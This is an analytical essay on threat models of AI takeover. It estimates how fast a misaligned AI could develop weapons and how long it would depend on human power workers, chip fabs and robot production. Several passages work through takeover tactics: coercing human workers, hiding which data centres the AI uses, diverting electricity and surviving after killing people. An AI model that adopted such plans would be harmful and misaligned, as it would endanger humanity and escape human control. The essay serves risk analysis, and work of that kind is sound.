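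Neither agent can think of a hypothesis outside the list, invent a quicker test or answer several questions with one experiment. Luuk argues that a new method first needs checking at the old speed. He concedes that later tests could then be much faster, but his model leaves this out. He also treats more informative experiments as already covered by the ceiling on the speed-up. That doesn't follow, because the ceiling compares two agents that both need a separate test for each question, and a better experimenter might need fewer tests than either. The simulations do give good reason to think that choosing better among the listed hypotheses has limited value, because an agent that always chose perfectly was only 2% to 12% faster than one that chose perfectly 90% of the time.

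### Getting by with fewer tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do. They explain why in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. But they say an AI might find the answer in old data, think of a quicker test, or run many crude tests side by side. It might also combine several questions in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards, or skip the test by designing a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did something similar with GPS satellites, which they programmed with two clocks, one that used relativity and one that did not.

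Good theory can replace a test, but it's hard to know beforehand which theories are good enough, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested one at full scale, because its designers trusted the simple mechanism. They did not trust the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they exploded one in the New Mexico desert first. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb's explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

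Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Einstein as an example of how much a thinker can infer from little data. His theory of gravity already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it during the 1919 solar eclipse, so careful physicists did not need to wait for the eclipse. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Neither case is much like building a machine. Einstein's theory is a compact law, while a new machine may have thousands of parts that can each fail in a different way.

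The Human Genome Project is a closer comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as a case of people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years, and it took thirteen. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment, but eleven years had already passed by then. An AI might think of the better equipment in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it and get it to work.

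Some laboratories can already run many tests in parallel. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, cutting the cost of production by 40%. The process avoids one of biology's slowest steps because cells don't have to grow in each mixture. But the experiments still had to run in rounds, because the model needed the results of one batch to design the next. The task was also to improve a known process with a simple measure of success, which is much easier than inventing a new kind of machine.

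Computer prediction can replace some experiments. Amodei's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did better than decades of careful physical modelling. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that experimenters had measured over those same decades, and no such collection exists for a machine unlike any built before.

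### The dispute over molecular machines

In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny factories that would build objects by putting individual atoms or molecules in place. Yudkowsky has used this idea in a scenario where an AI makes "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and attack everyone at a set time.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such machines are possible in another supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Living cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Proteins help make harder materials, such as bone and wood. An AI could therefore use the machinery of cells to make its first tools, and use those to make smaller, more precise ones from stronger materials. Evolution has not done this, they say, because it works by small changes that must each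 be useful. An arm that moves single atoms is useless until it is complete, but an engineer can plan the whole arm in advance.

The supplement treats the problem as mostly one of thinking and suggests that testing would not take very long. It argues at length that the machines are possible but says much less about why the tests would be quick, even though the speed of a takeover depends on how long testing takes.

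In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal recounts the work of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that began in the early 2000s and hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. Its researchers wanted to use a tiny tool to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one of their simulations, a tool tip containing germanium failed four times out of five because the atoms tended to come away with the tip. Two such tips would also stick together if they met. A later paper by the group reported that the germanium tip worked every time, a result titotal finds surprising.

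The first obstacle turned out to be the imaging, not the tip. The physicist Philip Moriarty, whose team at the University of Nottingham did the collaboration's experiments, told titotal that they spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, they couldn't have told whether the atoms were in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with, and the calculations about diamond were of no practical use. titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, this kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

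Those 60 years are weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence could work, since the collaboration was small and short of money. The order in which the problems appeared is better evidence, because years of theoretical work had not revealed how hard the surface would be to see. A cleverer theorist might have missed this too.

Better simulation would help only up to a point. According to titotal, nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for systems of this kind, so chemists use approximations. High-quality ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. An AI might well find better approximations, but it would need measurements to identify their errors. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* adds that most of what an AI would need to learn is specific to nanomachines, so it couldn't collect the data secretly during unrelated work.

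Other critics doubt that the machines are possible. *grey goo is unlikely* argues that controlling a chemical reaction atom by atom takes a complicated group of surrounding atoms, much like an enzyme. Enzymes have to flex to work, and the weak bonds that let them flex break in strong heat, so machines built this way would share many of the limits of living things. Yudkowsky and Soares envision biological tools only for the first stage, but titotal doubts that this solves much, because a biological arm would not stop two diamond tips from sticking together.

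A commenter in the discussion *Will nanotech/biotech be what leads to AI doom?* argues that cells are already close to the physical limits of energy efficiency and data storage, so even a superintelligence could not design tiny robots that are vastly more capable overall. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that proteins hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Both could be right, since a stronger robot need not be more efficient. If the best tiny machines would resemble cells, an AI could start from existing cells, which might make its work easier.

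The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the important question is whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50%, and of a diamond one at about 5%. titotal thought the superintelligences would fail. If they relied on human staff, they would work at human speed, and if they wanted to do without people, they would first have to build an automated laboratory, which would need people and probably take years. Kokotajlo answered that human staff would only be carrying out instructions, and that with an obedient nation to help, the AIs might build the laboratory in less than a year, or at most a few.

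Both admitted that they were guessing. But even Kokotajlo, who expects far more of AI than titotal does, was talking about years, and he assumed the AIs would have a whole country working for them. He thought doing it in secret would probably be significantly harder. His scenario is much slower and takes far more resources than one in which an AI orders a few parts and has a decisive weapon within days.

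### Weapons that need little new science

An AI may not need molecular machines to take control. In the LessWrong discussion of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal said that the essay examined one proposed method and did not refute AI risk as a whole. The takeover scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book deliberately avoids assuming general-purpose manufacturing at the atomic scale. Kokotajlo thinks that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or more to develop, they would probably have found a better way to take over by then.

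Many smaller improvements lie between today's weapons and Drexler's factories. The less an AI changes, the sooner it can be fairly sure that the weapon works. New targeting software for an existing drone might need a few days of test flights. A new engine needs a test stand and someone to build the prototypes, and a new material may need laboratory work before anyone can design an engine that uses it.

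An AI planning a surprise attack has to be very sure its weapons will work, since a failure would expose it. Suppose a new weapon has 20 untried parts, each with a 95% chance of working the first time, and all of them must work. If the parts fail independently, the weapon has a 36% chance of working. Raising that to 90% would require each part to be about 99.5% reliable. An engineer who relied on testing alone would need about 600 trials of a part without a failure to be 95% confident that it was that reliable. Many of those trials could run in parallel, and good theory would replace some of them. But an AI in a hurry would have a strong reason to prefer weapons that armies have already tested.

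## How long an AI would depend on human workers

An AI that took control quickly using existing weapons would still need electricity afterwards. People run the power stations, bring them fuel, mend the lines and replace broken servers. If the AI killed those workers, or if they all refused to work, its computers would eventually stop. How soon would depend on which supply ran out first.

### What stops when people stop work

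The electricity would almost certainly fail before the computers wore out. A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Automatic controls do most of this, but power stations break down every day, and operators have to start others to replace them. If everyone walked away, stations would fail one by one until the rest could not meet demand, and safety equipment would then disconnect those too. This would probably take hours or days. Restarting a grid after a total shutdown takes crews at many stations and substations, working in a fixed order.

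American coal power stations have enough coal to run for months without deliveries, but they could stop about a day after losing their staff. *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), estimates that stocks in September 2026 would last an average of 111 to 114 days, depending on the type of coal. Most of that coal lies in heaps outdoors. The bunkers that feed the boilers typically hold about a day's supply, and workers refill them from the heaps with bulldozers and conveyors. Most gas-fired stations keep little or no fuel on site and depend on a pipeline.

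A nuclear reactor runs for 18 to 24 months on one load of fuel, so it needs workers far more than it needs deliveries. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Reuters reporter Benjamin Mallet quoted the French utility EDF as saying that its nuclear stations could run for three months with 25% fewer staff, and for two to three weeks with 40% fewer. Petroleum Economist's *Covid-19 strains French nuclear model* (2020) adds that reactors have to close if staffing falls below a minimum. A misaligned AI might ignore that rule, but it would still lack the workers to do the maintenance.

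EDF described a manageable shortage, with office staff at home and operators still at work. Other utilities went further to protect a few essential workers. In Vienna, 53 technicians ate, slept and worked inside the power stations in two-week shifts, according to BloombergQuint's *How Power and Gas Utilities Keep Energy Flowing in the Pandemic*. Many British networks stopped all but essential maintenance and looked up former employees they could call back. A grid can evidently run for weeks with far fewer people if the right ones stay, but nobody has tried running one with no people.

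A data centre that lost grid power would switch to batteries, which last for minutes, and then to diesel generators, which usually have enough fuel on site for one to three days. Cooling depends on the same power, and the densest AI servers overheat within minutes if the coolant stops moving. Many sites also need a steady supply of treated water.

An AI could make these stocks last longer by switching most of itself off. Two days of diesel at full load would last nearly three weeks at a tenth of the load, if the power used for cooling fell in proportion. The AI might also move to a site with its own solar panels and batteries, or to one next to a small hydroelectric dam, since many small dams are already run remotely. A few copies might keep running there for months or longer, but they would have very little equipment for controlling the world, and any people left alive could disconnect them.

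### How long the chips would last

Hardware failures disrupt an AI less once it has been trained, because it can run as many separate copies, and a broken server then stops only the copies that use it. In ordinary training, all the chips work in step, so each failure stops the whole run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a training run on 100,000 of Meta's AI chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting at that scale takes about ten minutes, so only 44% of the time would go into useful training.

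Most breakdowns also need no new parts. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) recorded 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand chips. Restarting the software or the machine fixed 50 of them. The other eight required a replacement part, only one of which was an AI chip. The paper counts these eight replacements as a failure rate of about 6.25% a year.

Other estimates are higher. TrendForce (2024) reports one of about 9% a year, worked out from the interruptions Meta had while training its Llama 3 model, and warns that chips probably fail more often after a year of heavy use. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing a repair by the manufacturer. If nobody replaced anything and the rates stayed constant, the share of machines still working would be:

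| Source of the rate | Failure rate | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DumpsterCluster* | 6.25% a year | 94% | 72% |
| TrendForce | 9% a year | 91% | 62% |
| IBM, lower figure | 2% a month | 78% | 30% |
| IBM, higher figure | 5% a month | 54% | 5% |

The range is wide partly because each source counts different things as failures. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has collected some evidence for the longer lifetimes. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020. However, the table leaves out shared equipment, such as pumps and network switches. One such failure can disable hundreds of healthy chips, and without a technician they stay disabled.

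Microsoft came closest to testing a data centre without people. In 2018 it sealed 864 servers in a steel tube full of dry nitrogen and left them on the seabed off Scotland for two years. They failed at one-eighth the rate of its servers on land, and the team left the broken ones switched off. The engineers suspected that the servers did better because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and nobody was there to bump into the equipment. The tube got its electricity from the shore. It also held ordinary servers in cold water, and AI chips running much hotter might do worse.

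AI already does some repair work, but a person still has to remove the faulty part and fit a new one. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) report in *HardwareDx* that Google's system for finding faulty parts reduced machines' time out of service by 16–18%. At Meta, a diagnostic program correctly identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused.

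An AI could go a year or more, and perhaps five, without new chips, but most data centers could run for only a few days without a working power grid. If an AI suddenly killed everyone, most of its computers would shut down within about a week with today's equipment.

### Whether control requires self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency is the point at which an AI could keep its computers, power and supply chains running without people. Cotra (2026), in the essay *Self-sufficient AI*, uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the AIs must be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain what exists, and eventually also mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. Cotra points out that knowing how to do this is not enough, because an AI might know how to run a power station with robots but be unable to if people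 had never installed the robots.

To cause human extinction, an AI would need to be self-sufficient, unless it did not mind being destroyed too. In 2025 RAND, an American think tank, listed the ability to operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, according to The Sociable. Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that if people have permanently lost control, the AI can build whatever it lacks afterwards. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep robust control while people still did key physical jobs.

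That control would be decisive only if the workers could not use their position to end it. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's gas, water and electricity. Civil servants also refused to carry out orders, and the coup collapsed after four days.

Coercion has worked on a large scale too. By the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them by force. They made up about a quarter of the workforce. Some worked slowly or sabotaged what they made, but German arms production still reached its wartime peak that year. The system relied on guards, police and informers. An AI could replace the informers with phones and cameras, but until it had robots it would need human guards as well as workers, and would have to control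 both.

Many people would keep working without being threatened, because their own families need the electricity. A strike that shut down the grid would also stop hospitals and water pumps. Opponents might avoid that harm by cutting off only the data centres. Large ones usually have their own high-voltage connections, which a few engineers could switch off without blacking out a city. An AI that depended on people would therefore have to guard those switches or hide which data centres it was using.

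The longer an AI had to keep its hardware running, the more people it would need. A big gas-fired power station employs a few dozen people and a data centre perhaps one or two hundred, so a few hundred people might keep one site running for some weeks using spare parts already in stock. After a year, the site would need new pumps, filters and transformers, so the AI would also depend on workers in the factories that make them, the mines that supply those factories, and the farms that feed all these workers.

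In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. She asked the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee about a future in which millions of robots did most of the work and roughly a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces, did the rest on an AI's instructions. Lee agreed that AI might be able to direct a whole society through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are scattered. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be at that mine to do the other 1%.

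Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the fall in the number of human workers an AI would need. If that number fell to a few thousand, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain an AI takeover. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep a large part of the economy running, which gives people many opportunities to refuse. It could still be in charge while it depended on them, but its position would be less secure.

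They disagree even more about when this will happen. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. He has reported on Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well when he saw them, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they were not. He suspects repairs and thin profits held them back.

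Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what today's humanoid robots lack. Cotra believes the main problem is their control software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and wear out too soon. Robots that had to go back to the factory every week with worn elbow motors would need many human mechanics. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that every major sector of the economy would still stop completely if people left it, however many machines it uses. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could produce anything at all in a sector, even very slowly.

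### How quickly people could build robot workers

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. One of their methods is to take present growth and speed it up by as much as wars have sped up other industries. The other is to look for the factories and parts that would run out first.

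They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Output of established products grew more slowly. The industry made about 570,000 robotic arms, and production of these arms was doubling about every eight years.

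The wartime comparison uses the factor by which production grew each year, before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
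| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| American and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière put the range in the most comparable cases at 1.4 to 2.2. The synthetic rubber industry grew proportionally much faster, but it started near zero and took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

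In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027. By then they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year, with output doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. The wartime ratios would raise that growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. Three years at those rates would multiply output by about 43 to 166, giving roughly 9 to 33 million robots a year by the end of 2030, which the study rounds to 10 to 30 million.

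The second method gives a lower estimate. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and more often ten to twelve. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes over two years, although converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building factories. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build them, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

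The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about three million a year of one important type. Each humanoid in the study's design needs six, so that is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, though this is still about 30 times the number built in 2025. Making the gears requires no clean rooms or exotic machinery, and the study estimates that strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Robots with very dexterous hands might each need at least three times as many gears.

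Combining the two methods, Denain and Rivière find that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They call 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion. They leave out the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which they expect to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. The scenario also starts with robots that can already do the work, and such robots could arrive later than 2027 or not at all.

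The total number of robots matters more to an AI than how many are made each year. If production grew at a steady percentage rate from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million, factories would make about 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids over the three years, and fewer if most of the growth came late. A robot that worked around the clock might replace three people on eight-hour shifts. On that generous assumption, the robots could do the work of 13 to 23 million people, which is near the bottom of Cotra's "tens of millions". So a shortage of robots might not prevent self-sufficiency in the early 2030s. But the robots would also have to be skilled enough, last long enough and be in the right places, and most would probably be in warehouses and factories far from the mines and power lines an AI needs.

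### Queues and floors in chips and power

Chips and electrical equipment have longer lead times than robots. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long AI companies have to wait as their plans grow:

| What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of AI chips | about half a year |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about 2 years |
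| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Some of this time is spent waiting in queues. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, while Epoch AI would have expected a project of that size to take about two years. xAI saved time by moving into an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas generators instead of waiting for a new building or a full grid connection.

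Power equipment has some of the longest queues. By the end of 2025, the main makers of large gas turbines had sold most of what they could deliver before 2029. American buyers of large transformers typically waited about two and a half years, compared with about one year in 2021, even though the work itself had not become slower. Building a large transformer still takes months, and the slowest physical step, drying the insulation in a vacuum oven, takes days. Paying to skip the queue moves one buyer ahead of others without adding to the supply, so it helps a single rich customer much more than a whole industry trying to expand.

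An AI in control of a country could avoid both queues by cutting off other customers. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so existing power stations could supply many times as much computing if homes and factories went without. But the AI would depend on those people and industries to maintain the power stations, so it could not divert much of their electricity until it had replaced them.

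Money does less to shorten delays in chip factories, or fabs. A silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, in which machines repeatedly coat it, print a pattern on it and etch it. This takes about three months on average and up to five for the most advanced chips, followed by several weeks of packaging and testing. For much of that time the wafer is waiting for a free machine. Fabs can move urgent wafers to the front of every line, which roughly halves the total. The remaining month or two is close to the minimum for that design and process, and an engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long to see the effect on a finished chip.

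The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, roughly 50 to 65 a year. According to Epoch AI, ASML's equipment takes 12 to 18 months to be delivered, and about two years in total before the fab has installed it and learned to make good chips with it. Much of this wait is also time spent in a queue, which a buyer can shorten by paying more, but only until it is getting every machine ASML makes. After that, ASML's suppliers, including the firm that polishes the mirrors, have to expand before ASML can make more.

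Fab construction time is more flexible. American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years, not counting permits, and Taiwanese companies have often built theirs much faster at home. Even some delays that people attribute to chemistry depend on the choice of material. Ordinary concrete takes about a month to reach its design strength, but airports repair runways with special cements that can carry aircraft within hours.

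### Would AI speed up chip-making by only 20 to 30%?

A sceptical estimate from inside the chip industry is that AI would speed up the growth of chip manufacturing by only 20 to 30% over the next two to three years, even if it did all office work at ten times human speed and had working humanoid robots. Capacity for leading-edge chips is growing by about 14% a year, so this would raise the growth rate to 17 or 18%. After three years, fabs would be able to make only about 8 to 11% more chips than they could have otherwise.

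This is quite believable for the first two years. Nearly all the chips made in that time will come from machines that fabs already own or have ordered. Robots would add little inside the fabs, where automatic carriers already move the wafers and people mostly do repairs. Faster defect analysis would help, but engineers would still have to wait for the next batch of wafers to confirm each improvement.

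The estimate is a much weaker guide to later years. Chip-makers planned growth of 14% a year to meet the demand they expected, and they are wary of building fabs that might stand idle, so faster growth is physically possible. If an emergency sped up the growth of chip production by the same factor as wars have sped up the growth of weapons production, capacity would grow by 60 to 150% a year. That is probably too optimistic, because car factories could switch to making tanks and aircraft, but no similar industry could switch to making lithography machines. Synthetic rubber is a better comparison, since it also needed specialised new plants. It suggests that a determined effort would achieve little in the first year or two but a great deal by the fourth.

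The estimate also doesn't allow for an AI that finds a different way to make chips or gets more out of the chips it has. A company can get more AI chips without waiting for new lithography machines by outbidding phone makers for space in the same fabs. Shulman pointed out that better software can let the same chips run more copies of the AI.

Slow fabs would hardly delay the takeover itself. An AI whose chips fail at 9% a year would still have half of them after seven years and could use that time to expand production with human workers. At IBM's highest failure rate, half the chips would fail in only about 13 months.

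An AI may depend on human workers longest in chip fabs. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Each trial would take at least as long as a wafer takes to go through the steps being tested. Until one of these approaches worked, an AI that wanted new chips would have good reason to keep the specialists alive and working.

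## How fast machines could build more machines

An AI with robots for every job in the supply chain could keep its computers running and also build factories that make more robots. Production could then expand without waiting for people to grow up and learn a trade. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). If the AI cannot win with existing weapons and has to outproduce its opponents, this growth could determine how long a takeover takes. The time needed to outproduce them depends mainly on how quickly the robots and factories can double in number.

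### Three stages

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, like the workers with earpieces that Cotra imagined, and plans the work of whole factories. They guess that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as AI takes over office jobs. Together, these one-time gains would multiply output by about ten.

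In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Factories would make parts for one another's machines, and together they could produce everything they are made of, so no single robot would have to be able to copy itself. In the third stage, production shifts to nanotechnology, if it is possible at all, because small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long robot factories would take to double for the first time. One starts from American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If they had turned all of that value into more equipment and buildings, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Good AI management might cut this to a year or less.

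The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night, at twice the speed of an average worker, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. That price is for a robot built in an existing factory. If the robots also had to build the factories, the doubling time would be one to two years, though cheap AI engineering might shorten that to about one year.

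Both methods give about a year, but each relies on a guessed correction of at least a factor of two. The researchers call their work a rough note and, in their appendix, allow for a few years.

They expect growth to speed up later, because products usually become cheaper as factories make more of them. They estimate from data on other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the number of robots doubles every year at first. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this continued, any number of doublings would fit into six years, so something must eventually stop the acceleration.

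Davidson and Hadshar look at animals to get an idea of the maximum speed at which machines could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. But laboratory rats are given their food and cages, while a robot economy would have to produce the equivalent of both.

### What industrial statistics imply

Damon Binder, a physicist who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, has made more detailed estimates from government statistics. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he calculates how fast American industry could copy itself, assuming that robots and AI can do every job but technology otherwise stays the same.

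His data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the value of the electricity that aluminium smelters buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

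The calculation is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy that makes only machinery. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials, wears out d dollars of machinery, and requires b dollars of machinery to be in place. The remaining 1 − a − d dollars can become new machinery, so the stock grows at a yearly rate of

g = (1 − a − d) / b

If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.8, then g is 0.5 a year. A stock that grows steadily at rate g doubles in about 0.69/g years, or about 17 months here.

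Real industries depend on one another. Steelworks, for example, need machinery, and machinery makers need steel. Binder therefore uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of 398 industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible, while supplying each other's needs. In that mix, machinery would rise from 1% of today's output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

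Binder adds the main costs one at a time. The table gives the doubling time in months, first with plants working around the clock but stopping for maintenance, and then with plants that never stop:

| What the calculation includes | With maintenance stops | Without any stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers added | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy added | 12 | 7 |
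| Construction and delivery delays added | 14 | 9 |
| Part of the output consumed by people | 26 | 15 |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns, so it would double in 9 to 14 months with delays included and everything reinvested. Robots cost $30,000 each in this calculation. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with today's working hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 years, excluding mining costs and delays.

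On the same figures, Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain from better-directed workers looks optimistic. Running every plant around the clock, with stops for maintenance, raises the growth rate by only about 40% compared with normal working hours. Workers can't produce much more without more machines.

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second part of the series, Binder estimates how long the present American economy would take to reach that mix. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because both industries are small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity takes longer, since the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. If the economy invested half its output and new equipment took six months to start working, electricity production would double in 4.3 years and double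 again 2.3 years later.

An AI that controlled the country could start sooner by diverting electricity from other users. Other harsh measures would help less. Binder finds that investing more than about 70% of output barely speeds up growth, because the machinery industry can expand only so fast. If people kept their present living standards, scrapping unneeded buildings and equipment for materials would save a few months at most.

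Starting small delays growth by years rather than decades. In a simpler model, Binder imagines a separate robot economy that receives a fixed share of national output every year and reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if the share is 13%, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only seven years because the robot economy soon produces far more equipment than it receives. An AI with modest funds could in principle start this way, but it would have to operate for a decade without interference.

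Present production methods suit human workers, and a robot economy would probably change them. It would not need offices, canteens or vehicles with drivers' cabs. It would buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because an economy that doubles every year would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasted 30 years. Some old methods would become attractive again. In 1947, steelmaking used more workers than it does now but less machinery per tonne, a trade-off that makes sense when robot labour is cheap. Allowing for such changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

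That estimate is less certain than the one for present methods. It is fairly clear that a factory without people does not need an office block, but much less clear how cheaply someone could build a furnace that only has to last two years. Binder took his limits on such savings from the AI model Claude, which estimated them without test data.

### How realistic full automation is

Binder assumes for every doubling time that machines can do every necessary job, and no economy has come close to that. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines without human labour. Jones and Tonetti emphasise the period before that point, when the tasks that people still do hold back growth.

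Binder thinks a few such tasks would delay the explosion only slightly. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold, a little over four doublings, before workers ran short. But as Lee pointed out, the remaining jobs would be scattered. An AI trying to outproduce its human opponents also could not count on people's help.

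In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% more reasonable, even though they expect AI's abilities to improve enormously. Part of their disagreement with Binder is about timing, since he starts counting only once automation is complete. Another part is that they forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of what an economy produces, while Binder counts physical output. If machines made goods very cheap, the number of factories could grow much faster than GDP.

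Binder's work is better evidence that rapid growth is possible than that it will happen. A forum post sharing the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) makes this criticism, saying that his analyses reveal very little about how likely an industrial explosion is. Binder argues that competition would make an explosion hard to prevent, because a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, and he expects that some country would always allow them. His argument about incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't show how likely the robots are to be good enough.

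The most advanced computer chips are another possible obstacle. In the discussion of Binder's first part, one reader argued that chip factories, which take a long time to build, could hold everything else back, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so it could build many more chip factories in advance, but he said he had not studied the question in detail. But an industry that makes up a small share of costs can still stop the others if a single company makes a machine they all need.

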